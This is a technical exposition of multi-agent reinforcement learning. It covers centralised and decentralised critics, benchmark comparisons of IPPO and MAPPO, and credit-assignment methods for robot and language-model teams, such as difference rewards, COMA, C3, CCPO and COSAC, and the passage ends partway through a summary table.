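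If all the values are large and positive, every action is pushed upwards and the differences between actions are hard to pick out. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline V(h), the value of the situation before the agent acts. This does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities sum to 1 and an equal push on every action cancels out. The result is the action's advantage, which an algorithm can estimate from one step of experience as r + γV(h′) − V(h). Suppose the critic values the situation at 5, the agent earns 1, and the critic values the next situation at 6. With γ = 1, the estimated advantage is 2, so the algorithm makes the action more probable. It also moves the critic's estimate of the first situation from 5 towards 7.

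### MADDPG, IPPO and MAPPO

Three well-known methods extend this scheme to teams. In all three, each actor receives only its own agent's history, and the designer keeps only the actors after training.

| Method | What the critic receives in training | What the critic estimates |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | One agent's own history | The value of the situation |
| MAPPO | The global state, in some versions with the histories | The value of the situation |
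| MADDPG | Every agent's observations and actions | The value of the joint action |

Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) in 2017. It suits continuous actions, such as a force or a steering angle. Each agent i has its own critic Qᵢ and an actor that outputs one action instead of probabilities over actions.

1. The algorithm draws past steps from a memory of all the agents' observations, actions and rewards.
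2. Slowly changing copies of all the actors choose the actions that would come next, and a copy of critic i puts a value on them. As the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows, the target is agent i's reward plus γ times that value, or the reward alone if the run has ended.
3. Critic i moves its estimate for the stored joint action towards the target.
4. Actor i changes its parameters so that its action shifts in the direction that raises Qᵢ, while the other agents' actions stay as they were.

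Because each agent has its own critic, MADDPG also works when agents have different or opposed rewards. With a joint reward, all the critics learn from the same reward signal. MADDPG's policy updates rely on small changes to actions, which are impossible when the choice is between discrete actions such as "left" and "right", so implementations replace the choice with a smooth approximation.

IPPO and MAPPO both build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far a policy can move on the evidence of one batch of experience. For each action in the batch, PPO computes the ratio ρ between the action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. It then maximises the average of

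min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where A is the advantage, ε is a small number, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and A = 2, raising an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts this quantity from 2 to 2.4, and raising it further gains nothing. The cap lets PPO make several passes over one batch before discarding it. A2C, an older method without the cap, can make only one.

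In IPPO, each agent runs PPO with a critic that receives only that agent's history. In MAPPO, a centralised critic estimates the value of the team's situation, and every agent uses the advantage computed from that estimate. The two methods are otherwise the same, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of what central information adds.

### Why the average gradient is the same

The extra information in MADDPG was expected to make coordinated behaviour easier to learn, and later papers credited centralised critics with faster, steadier and more robust training. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) noted that nobody had proved or properly tested these claims. The paper's own proof, which *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) later extended, covers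 critics that have converged to the correct values.

Let Q(h, a) be the value that a centralised critic assigns to the joint history and joint action, and Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) the value that agent i's own critic assigns to its own history and action. The two are related by

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ].

Agent i's own critic gives the average of the centralised critic's values over everything the teammates might have observed and done. The expected gradient is the same with either critic because the factor ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) depends only on agent i's history and action. With the centralised critic, the averaging over teammates happens across many updates instead of inside the critic.

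The Climb Game shows how this affects cooperation. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and the table gives the team's reward for each pair of choices.

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average for agent 1 if agent 2 picks at random | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Agent 1's own critic learns the bottom row, where C has the highest value. A centralised critic learns the whole table, including the 11. But when agent 1 tries A, this critic returns 11, −30 or 0 depending on agent 2's action, and these values also average −6.33. C is also best on average for agent 2. In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that both kinds of critic led the team to C-C, which earns 5. A single controller always found A-A because it can directly make that pair more probable, whereas with separate actors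 the algorithm can only make A more probable for one agent at a time.

In other studies the teams got a little further. From C-C, agent 2 gains by switching to B, which earns 6, and agent 1 then gains by also switching to B, which earns 7. They stop there because the team loses 30 if either agent tries A alone. This fits the return of 7 that Bhustali and colleagues observed for most teams with a centralised critic. They also found that IPPO did about as well as MAPPO.

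In the two-lever problem, agent 2 does not know which lever is live, and giving that information to the critic does not solve this. If agent 1 always pulls the live lever and agent 2 pulls left, the critic returns 1 when left is live and 0 when it is not. Agent 2's history is the same in both cases, so the updates push its single policy towards whichever lever is live, and on average they cancel. A critic given only agent 2's history would return 0.5 for both levers every time.

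### Noisier updates from a better-informed critic

The lever example also shows a disadvantage of centralisation. Both critics give the same average, but the centralised critic's values jump between 1 and 0. Lyu and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient is at least as large with a centralised critic as with individual critics, and that the difference depends on how much Q(h, a) varies with what the teammates saw and did.

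A game in which two agents make breakfast shows how teammates' actions add variance to learning with a centralised critic. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the agent choosing the drink picks at random, the other agent's decentralised critic values cereal at 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. A centralised critic returns 3 or 0 for cereal and 1 or 0 for pickles, depending on the drink. Both methods come to prefer cereal, but learning is less steady with the centralised critic.

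This theorem assumes perfect critics. In practice critics have to be learned, which gives the centralised critic an advantage. Its value for cereal with milk is 3 however often the other agent chooses milk. The individual critic has to average rewards of 3 and 0, so if the other agent begins to choose milk 90% of the time, the critic's estimate for cereal has to climb from 1.5 to 2.7. Until it does, the actor learns from an outdated value. Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which centralised critics give less biased but noisier updates than individual critics.

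The proof covers critics that estimate the value of actions. The critics in IPPO and MAPPO estimate only the value of situations, and these methods estimate an action's effect from the rewards that follow. In the two-lever problem, agent 2's advantage is then 0.5 or −0.5 with either critic, so neither is noisier. When some starting states are much worse than others, a critic that receives the state can make the updates less noisy by accounting for a bad start. The ordering that Lyu and colleagues prove therefore need not hold for MAPPO.

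In experiments with 20 runs per method, centralised and individual critics performed about equally on most tasks, including StarCraft battles, predator-prey and box-pushing. Where they differed, the individual critics usually did better. In Cleaner, a maze in which agents earn rewards for reaching new squares, the best plan is to split up, but both agents in teams trained with a centralised critic took the longer path. In a task where agents must catch a moving target together, the centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew from 6×6 to 12×12.

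### Critics that receive only the state

The equal-gradient result applies to critics that receive histories. Many implementations give the critic the true state instead, because it is compact and accurate. Lyu and colleagues prove that this can bias the gradient, so more training does not necessarily lead to a good policy.

In the Dec-Tiger example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. At each step, two agents can each listen or open a door. When both listen, the team's reward is −2 and each agent gets a hint that is right 85% of the time. The reward is 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. One possible policy is for both agents to listen twice, after which each opens the door its own hints favour, or guesses if they conflict.

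At the start, this plan is worth −16.175. Listening twice gives a reward of −4, and opening then averages −12.175 because the agents open different doors about a quarter of the time. A state-only critic values the same plan at −18.175 because the state includes the tiger's position but not how often the agents have listened. Over a run, the agents listen at two steps out of three, so given only the state, a team that has just listened appears to have a two-in-three chance of listening again. The critic's estimate is therefore based on an average of three rounds of listening instead of two.

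An error of 2 is small, but it grows once the agents have gathered information. Suppose both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. Opening the right-hand door would then be correct with probability 99.9%, and listening once more before opening it is worth about 18. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which omits the penalty for listening.) The state-only critic still assigns listening a value of −18.175, whatever the agents have heard, so the actors cannot learn from it that gathering information is worthwhile.

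The bias does little harm in tasks where an agent's latest observation contains nearly all the information it needs. In the original StarCraft benchmark, each unit can see the enemies near it, and distant ones rarely affect its best move. When Lyu and colleagues tested different critics in COMA, a method that compares each agent's action with its alternatives, the state-only critic did best on most of the StarCraft battles they tried. This may explain why state-only critics became common. The bias even helped in a task called Move Box, where two agents can push a heavy box to a near target for a reward of 10 or a far one for 100. Teams with a state-only critic reached the far target, while teams with history-based critics settled for the near one.

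A critic that receives both the histories and the state avoids the bias, because its values for each history average to the correct value. In theory its updates are the noisiest, yet it did very well in the experiments, apparently because accurate values are easier to learn when the state is available. Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the safe choice. They recommend individual critics when no simulator can provide the state or the teammates' histories.

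### Independent and centralised learning in benchmarks

In 2021, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks with a joint reward in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They tuned each algorithm on one task per environment, then trained it on every task with five random seeds. Methods that can learn only from fresh data, such as IPPO and MAPPO, got ten times as many training steps as those that reuse old data. The table gives the highest average return that IPPO and MAPPO reached during training, with 95% confidence intervals, on the StarCraft maps and in a simulated warehouse.

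| Task | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s vs 1sc | 20.24 ± 0.01 | 20.25 ± 0.00 |
| StarCraft, 3s5z | 13.36 ± 2.08 | 20.39 ± 1.14 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 17.97 ± 3.44 | 17.14 ± 4.39 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 11.37 ± 1.15 | 17.78 ± 0.44 |
| StarCraft, 3s vs 5z | 19.36 ± 6.15 | 18.17 ± 4.17 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 20.22 ± 1.76 | 21.16 ± 1.50 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 31.82 ± 10.71 | 49.42 ± 1.22 |
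| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 19.78 ± 3.12 | 27.00 ± 1.80 |

These figures are returns, and a higher return does not always mean a higher win rate. IPPO's and MAPPO's intervals are clearly separate on only five of the 19 tasks that are not matrix games. MAPPO is ahead on four (two StarCraft maps and both four-robot warehouses) and IPPO on one, a navigation task. Papoudakis and colleagues explain the warehouse results by the narrow passages. Four robots have to coordinate to avoid blocking each other, and each sees only the squares next to it, whereas two robots rarely meet.

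The centralised and independent versions of A2C, which differ only in their critics, also gave mixed results. The centralised version matched or beat the independent one on most tasks, but on the StarCraft map corridor it earned 8.97 while the independent one earned 18.59.

The choice of learning algorithm often mattered more than centralisation. With four robots in the tiny warehouse, MADDPG scored 0.54, COMA 1.16, QMIX 0.30 and independent Q-learning 0.72, while the independent and centralised versions of PPO and A2C all scored at least 26. The four low-scoring algorithms learn values for actions, whereas PPO and A2C learn only the value of the situation. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that the warehouse's rare rewards are too weak a signal for learning the value of every action. They attribute MADDPG's poor results across the discrete tasks to its smooth approximation of discrete choices.

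The matrix game results match the theory about cooperation. In the penalty game, two different pairs of actions earn 10, mixing them up earns a penalty, and a safe pair earns 2. Over 25 rounds, all nine algorithms, with or without centralised critics, earned the maximum of 250 when there was no penalty and about 50, the total for always playing the safe pair, when the penalty was 25 or more.

More recent comparisons also disagree. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), IPPO and MAPPO both did well in most scenarios, but IPPO beat MAPPO in three of them. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports that MAPPO learned faster than independent learners in a board game that mixes cooperation and competition, and kept earning more reward in the long run.

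### The measured cost of decentralised execution

Unlike these benchmarks, the maintenance study by Bhustali and colleagues shows how far teams fall short of the best possible central control. The next table gives the extra cost of each method's best policy from ten training runs, as a percentage of the near-optimal central plan's cost. The columns differ in how many of the four components must work.

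| Method | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller for all components (DDQN) | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Separate actions, but every agent sees everything (DCMAC) | 6.8% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Own information, centralised critic, reuses old data (IACC) | 6.3% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Own information, own critic, reuses old data (IAC) | 14.9% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
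| MAPPO | 7.4% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| IPPO | 8.6% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

With full redundancy, where one working component is enough, DCMAC's agents have all the information that the central plan uses but still cost 6.8% more. IACC's agents, which have only their own information, cost 6.3% more. Lack of information at execution therefore seems to explain little of the loss on this task. A more likely cause is that the algorithm updates each agent's choices separately. DCMAC's best team maintained only component 2 instead of components 1 and 2. Once a team has settled on one component, a second agent that starts making repairs on its own adds cost until the two learn to stagger their work.

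Bhustali and colleagues report an average loss of 10.3% for decentralised methods, but this figure includes DCMAC. Without DCMAC, the average for the six methods whose agents act only on their own information is 10.9%.

The centralised critic helped most in IACC, which had a loss of 6.3% compared with 14.9% for IAC. Both methods reuse old data, and Bhustali and colleagues blame this for IAC's difficulties, because early runs with poor actions can dominate what it learns from. Old data also reflects how teammates used to behave, which an independent learner cannot correct for. MAPPO and IPPO learn only from fresh data. Compared with IPPO, MAPPO's centralised critic reduced the loss by about one percentage point with full redundancy, but increased it by more than that when two components had to work.

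### Belief-conditioned critics for teams of language models

A language model's history is a long text, and a critic that receives two such texts has to learn which parts matter. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds a small network, the belief encoder, that does part of this work. For each agent, the encoder receives structured facts available to that agent, including messages from its partner. It keeps a memory across turns and outputs a summary, the belief, which goes to both the actor and the critic.

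Training works as follows.

1. Two agents attempt a task together, each choosing its responses from its own history and belief.
2. After the attempt, a labelling rule reads the full record and the environment's hidden state. It writes down what was true at each turn and what the partner did.
3. The encoder learns to predict both from each agent's own information. These predictions give it feedback at every turn, even if the team earns a reward only at the end.
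4. A centralised critic receives both agents' beliefs and estimates the team's return. The resulting advantage, which is the same for both agents, makes their whole responses more or less probable.

After training, the designer discards the critic and the prediction outputs but keeps the encoder, because each actor still needs it to compute its belief. The hidden state affects training only through the labels, so the critic never receives it directly. This avoids the problem with state-only critics, provided the beliefs retain what matters from the histories.

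Chen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks each in Minecraft, web search and tool use. The table gives average success rates for Minecraft and tool use, and average answer-matching scores for web search.

| Task (number of test problems) | One trained agent | Team, ordinary centralised critic | Team, belief-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource gathering (7) | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
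| Bridge building (3) | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Cross-lingual search (30) | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Multi-source search (15) | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Phone-assistant tools (15) | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| File editing (13) | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

The team trained with an ordinary centralised critic did no better than the untrained model on cross-lingual search, where the untrained model scored 45.0%, and did worse than a single trained agent on file editing. In file editing, one agent can only read and the other can only write, so the reader must find each path and pass it on before the writer can act. The belief-conditioned team scored highest on all six tasks. Its largest gain over the ordinary critic was 18.3 points, on the phone-assistant tasks, where one agent has to keep track of which facts the other still lacks.

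The test sets are small, so the size of these gains is uncertain. With three bridge-building problems, a single failure in one run lowers that run's score by 33 points. Training with only one of the two kinds of prediction scored between the ordinary critic and the full method on every task, which suggests that both kinds help. But the belief reaches the actors as well as the critic, and Chen and colleagues did not test a version in which only the critic receives it. Their main comparison also has no team with independent critics, so the gains cannot be credited to centralised training.

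## Credit assignment: finding each agent's part in a shared reward

A joint reward measures how well a team did, but not how much each agent contributed. Credit assignment is the problem of working out those contributions. MAPPO does not solve this problem, because its critic gives every agent the same advantage.

Suppose ten agents each add +1 or −1 to the team's reward at random. Each contribution has a variance of 1, so the reward has a variance of 10, nine tenths of which is noise for any one agent. An agent's own choice changes the average reward by 2, while its teammates' choices add noise with a standard deviation of 3. The agent would have to try each action about 18 times before the difference in average reward reached twice its standard error, or about 198 times in a team of 100. If it were rewarded only for its own contribution, one try of each would be enough.

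*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) measures this noise using *opacity*, a quantity from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's 2001 work. Opacity is the variance of an agent's learning signal when its own action stays fixed and its teammates' actions vary. In the ten-agent team it is 9. The joint reward still pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but the learning signal gets noisier in proportion to the size of the team.

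### Lazy agents and free-riders

Noise slows learning, and a joint reward can also lead a team to settle into a bad division of labour. The best-known case is the lazy agent, which stands idle while its partner does the work, as in Sunehag and colleagues' maze experiments.

For example, suppose agent 1 has learned to earn a reward of 10 by itself, while agent 2 has learned nothing useful yet. When agent 2 moves, it gets in agent 1's way half the time, and each time the team's reward drops by 2. The team then averages 9 when agent 2 moves and 10 when it stays still, so training pushes agent 2 towards staying still, even if two skilled agents could earn 15 together.

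More accurate credit does not fix this, because credit measures what an action adds now, not what it could add after practice. Even a perfect measure of agent 2's contribution would be −1 for moving and 0 for staying still, which also favours staying still.

A lazy agent receives the same reward as its teammates, so it gains nothing from its idleness. A free-rider gains by sharing the benefit of the work while a partner bears the cost, which cannot happen under a pure joint reward because agents have no private costs. Papers on language models often use "free-riding" for both behaviours.

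### Difference rewards, COMA and the Shapley value

The oldest remedy, the *difference reward*, compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had done something else. For agent i it is

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ),

where a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the teammates' part of it, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. In the ten-agent team, a default that adds 0 leaves each agent with exactly its own +1 or −1, so all the noise from teammates disappears. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i did. Any change of action that raises Dᵢ therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount.

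This requires evaluating the reward one extra time for every agent, in a situation that never occurred. A designer who has a formula for the reward can do this with little computation. But if the action affects later events, a simulator has to play out the rest of the run again.

COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the extra runs by using a centralised critic. In the notation of the earlier sections, agent i's advantage is

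Aᵢ(τ, u) = Q(τ, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ | τᵢ) Q(τ, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over every action u′ᵢ that agent i could have taken. The sum is the average value of the agent's alternatives, weighted by how often it would choose them, while its teammates' actions stay as they were. COMA thus replaces the arbitrary default action with the agent's usual behaviour. Since this baseline does not depend on the action the agent took, it leaves the average gradient unchanged.

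The critic supplies all the values, so the credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates, and the critic has to learn a value for every joint action.

The *Shapley value* comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be what the team earns when only the agents in the set S take part. With n agents, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

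where the sum runs over every set S of the other agents. This is the amount that agent i adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble. The shares always add up to what the whole team earns. With ten agents, an exact calculation needs the earnings of 1,024 different sets.

The three methods can assign quite different credits. In the table below, each of two agents either works or does nothing, and the team earns 0 if neither works. The credits are for a run in which both worked. The COMA credits assume a perfect critic and that each agent works half the time.

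| Team earns if only agent 1 works / only agent 2 works / both work | Difference rewards | COMA | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 2 / 10 | 8 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 7 and 3 |
| 10 / 10 / 10 (either is enough) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| 0 / 0 / 10 (both are needed) | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

In the top row, agent 1's Shapley value is 7, the average of 6 (what it adds by joining first) and 8 (what it adds by joining second). Its difference reward, which counts only the second case, is 8.

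The middle row might suggest that the Shapley value is the better method, since difference rewards give no credit to two agents who both did useful work. But dividing earnings fairly is not the same as giving agents a good learning signal. Suppose either agent is enough and each working agent costs the team 1, so that the team earns 9 if one works and 8 if both do. When both work, each has a difference reward of −1, which correctly signals that one of them should stop. Each has a Shapley value of 4, so an agent trained to increase its own share would keep working. (Difference rewards have their own problem here, because both agents may stop at once.)

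### The lazy agent in language-model teams

The lazy agent problem reappeared when researchers began to train teams of language models on a joint reward. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, in which a meta-thinking agent plans and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The agents take turns, run on the same network with different instructions, and receive one reward for the final answer. ReMA trains them with a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no critic. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Every turn in an attempt receives the same score.

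Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had a substantial effect. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. Its messages were often blank or only repeated the plan. The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%.

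Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt have the same positive score, each turn of the shorter one gets three times the weight. Early in training, attempts with a lazy partner tended to be shorter, so the updates favoured them.

They wrongly claim that a short failed attempt receives a smaller penalty than a long one, when the division makes its penalty three times as large too. The division magnifies updates from short attempts whether they succeed or fail, so it should favour laziness only where short attempts succeed more often than the group's average.

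Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two terms to each message's score. The first rewards influence, which the algorithm measures by deleting a message from the record and computing how the probability of the next message changes. It averages this change over messages with a similar meaning from other attempts, so that the estimate does not depend on one choice of words. The formula as printed gives influential messages the lowest values, so the term's weight would have to be negative to reward influence. The second term scores a new action that lets the reasoning agent discard its own earlier messages and start again. The score depends on whether deleting those messages makes a correct final answer more probable, or a wrong one less probable.

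The table gives accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for teams built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, GRPO | 16.67% | 55.00% | 64.60% | 48.60% |
| ReMA | 13.33% | 50.00% | 57.92% | 42.58% |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.00% | 62.50% | 65.20% | 52.34% |
| Dr. MAMR, keeping the division by turns | 13.33% | 55.00% | 63.64% | 47.85% |
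| Dr. MAMR, no influence term | 13.33% | 52.50% | 63.38% | 45.31% |
| Dr. MAMR, no restarts | 16.67% | 57.50% | 63.90% | 50.58% |

The comparison with a single agent matters most, because a team that does worse than its own base model trained alone has gained nothing from collaboration. Over seven benchmarks, ReMA averaged 51.97%, the single agent 55.08% and Dr. MAMR 58.43%. The order was the same with a 14-billion-parameter model, although the single agent stayed slightly ahead on two benchmarks. Some of the differences amount to only a few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a 6.67-point difference there is two problems. ReMA's reward also collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps, so part of Dr. MAMR's improvement over ReMA may come from more stable training.

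A misleading message changes what comes next, so a message can be influential without being useful. The score for the final answer has to limit the effect of the influence term.

### Exact credit from a recorded transcript

Finding out what would have happened if a robot team had acted differently requires returning the world to its earlier state, which is usually impractical or impossible. COMA therefore estimates the answer with a critic. A team that communicates only through text is easier to return to an earlier state. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this in a method called C3, which assigns credit to one message as follows.

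1. The team attempts a task, and the system records everything that each agent reads and writes.
2. At the chosen message, the agent that wrote it produces several alternatives from the same context.
3. For each alternative, the system restores the transcript up to that point, inserts the alternative and lets the rest of the team finish, usually several times.
4. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives.

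If one plan leads to a correct answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four, their credits are 0.5 and −0.5.

Chen and colleagues prove that this credit is unbiased if the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next. The condition holds when each agent's input consists only of the question, fixed instructions and earlier messages. It fails if an agent changes a live website or a database that the system cannot restore.

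Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, shows that text alone can badly mislead when some of the state is hidden. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools, its choice always matches a hidden condition, and the team always succeeds. In one world, tool A always works and tool B works only under the condition in which the agent picks it. In another, the tools' roles are reversed. Both worlds produce identical records, but tool A is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Re-running can distinguish them only if it also restores the hidden condition. The survey also suggests that the subject is new, since only 4 of the 56 credit methods for language models that it classes as core are for several agents.

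#### How noisy the credit is

Unbiased credit can still be noisy. If n alternatives share B continuations equally, the variance that the continuations add to each credit is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. Four alternatives with four continuations each give σ²/3. The size of the team does not appear in the formula, and across six team designs with between 2 and 10 messages the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the prediction. Team size matters indirectly, because a fixed budget has to cover more messages. Eight continuations spread over five messages leave fewer than two alternatives for each, so there is nothing to compare.

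Long chains have a more basic difficulty. Chen and colleagues tested four alternatives for each team's opening message, with four continuations each. They split each alternative's continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. An agreement of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation between them.

| Team | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average | Agreement between halves |
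|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The noise roughly doubles from the shortest chain to the longest, but the differences between alternatives shrink by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so one version of its message is about as good as another. By the same arithmetic, ranking its alternatives as reliably as in the two-agent chain would take around a hundred continuations per alternative instead of two.

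#### Re-running compared with a critic

Chen and colleagues could check a critic directly because the true values are observable here. They trained a small language model on 400 decision points to predict the value of each alternative in the two-agent team, then tested it on points it had not seen. The reference was the average of 16 fresh continuations per alternative. The critic's rankings had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference, compared with 0.69 for C3's rankings, which used four continuations. Two independent references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the ceiling. Training the critic on up to four times as much data did not close the gap with C3. A larger critic might do better, and a critic needs no continuations once it is trained.

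Training with C3 helped most when messages had to be short. Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team, a Reasoner that plans and an Actor that answers, on Qwen3-4B with messages of at most 512 tokens. On MATH500, the team reached 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO (a version of GRPO that gives every agent the same score) and 69.3% with MAPPO, averaged over five training runs. On three other benchmarks, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO could be due to chance. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 reached 89.5% on MATH500, MAPPO 88.9% and the untrained team 88.5%. Much of the gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit.

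### Cheaper estimates

#### CCPO: removing the Thinker

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference reward whose default action is silence. A Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. For every joint attempt, the Solver also answers once without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the joint reward minus the reward for the solo answer, so it is positive only if the Thinker turned a wrong answer into a right one. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the joint and solo rewards, which gives more weight to the joint reward when the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

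Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo reward does not bias the Thinker's gradient, while Chen and colleagues prove that removing an agent gives biased credit no matter how many runs one collects. These results are compatible because the solo reward does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it shifts the credit of all the Thinker's possible messages equally and does not change their ranking. The shift does matter when a designer compares credit between agents, because removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not the value of one message against another.

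Chen and colleagues also measured the shift for the first agent of a three-agent team on 150 questions. On the 52 questions where it should matter most, its average absolute size was 0.20, with rewards between 0 and 1. The positive and negative shifts nearly cancelled, leaving a mean of +0.02. Each estimate rests on few runs, so some of the 0.20 is probably sampling noise.

The benefits in training were mixed. With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC 2023 it gained 10 points with two models and lost 12.5 with another. Each result comes from a single run, and the comparison does not adjust for CCPO's extra computation. The Thinker's contribution was modest to begin with. Removing it from three trained teams lowered their MATH500 scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points.

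#### SHARP: removing one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a planner that hands subtasks to workers with search and coding tools. Its method, SHARP, is named after the Shapley value but computes a difference reward. It hides one worker's result, keeps the others, and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as 0. Each agent's total reward is its credit plus the shared reward, weighted equally, and a small reward for valid tool calls. Because the total includes the shared reward, it still contains noise from teammates.

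On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the score was 47.00 with no individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner alone, 48.00 with credit for the workers alone, and 50.76 with credit for both. Computing the credit roughly doubled the time for each training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

Even after this training, only 12.96% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit. The remaining 83% or so made no difference when SHARP removed them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of this work is redundant or neutral. This is plausible, but if two workers both found the crucial fact, each would also receive 0, as in the case above where either agent is enough, so SHARP cannot distinguish them from useless workers.

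#### COSAC: fitting the reward

COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, avoids extra reward evaluations altogether. It is for teams whose agents act in a fixed order and see what earlier agents did. After a batch of ordinary attempts, it fits the team's reward as a sum of per-agent terms,

R(a) ≈ φ₁(a₁) + … + φₙ(aₙ),

by regression. This is the additive assumption behind VDN, but here the algorithm solves for the terms in one step instead of training networks. An agent's credit then has two parts. The direct part is the fitted value of its own action minus the average over the actions it might have taken. The indirect part is the change that its action causes in the expected contributions of later agents. To estimate the indirect part, COSAC has the current policies produce imaginary continuations and scores them with the fitted sum instead of the real reward.

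Free-form text has no fixed list of actions, so COSAC first groups messages. It groups answers to multiple-choice questions by the option chosen, and code by similarity of meaning.

The method is biased when the reward depends on combinations of actions. Deshmukh and colleagues show this with a two-agent game that pays +1 if the agents' choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. A sum of one term per agent cannot represent that rule. Over training, the additive version lost an average of 0.144 of the achievable reward, compared with 0.104 for a plain shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions cut the loss to 0.084, but the number of terms grows quickly with team size.

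In a simulated game with known credits, COSAC improved relative to the shared reward as the team grew. With two agents, the shared reward lost slightly less than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125), but with ten agents it lost more (0.125 against 0.102).

The evidence from language models is thinner. When rewarded for correct consensus, four small models that took turns answering ten science questions averaged 0.721 of the maximum reward over training with COSAC and 0.663 with the shared reward. On ten coding tasks the figures were 0.948 and 0.867, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 pairs of coding runs, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

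### What each method costs and where its credit goes wrong

The table counts only what a method needs beyond the team's ordinary training attempts.

| Method | Extra cost | Main weakness of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | None | Right on average, but noise grows with the team |
| Difference reward | One reward evaluation per agent | Two agents who can replace each other both get 0 |
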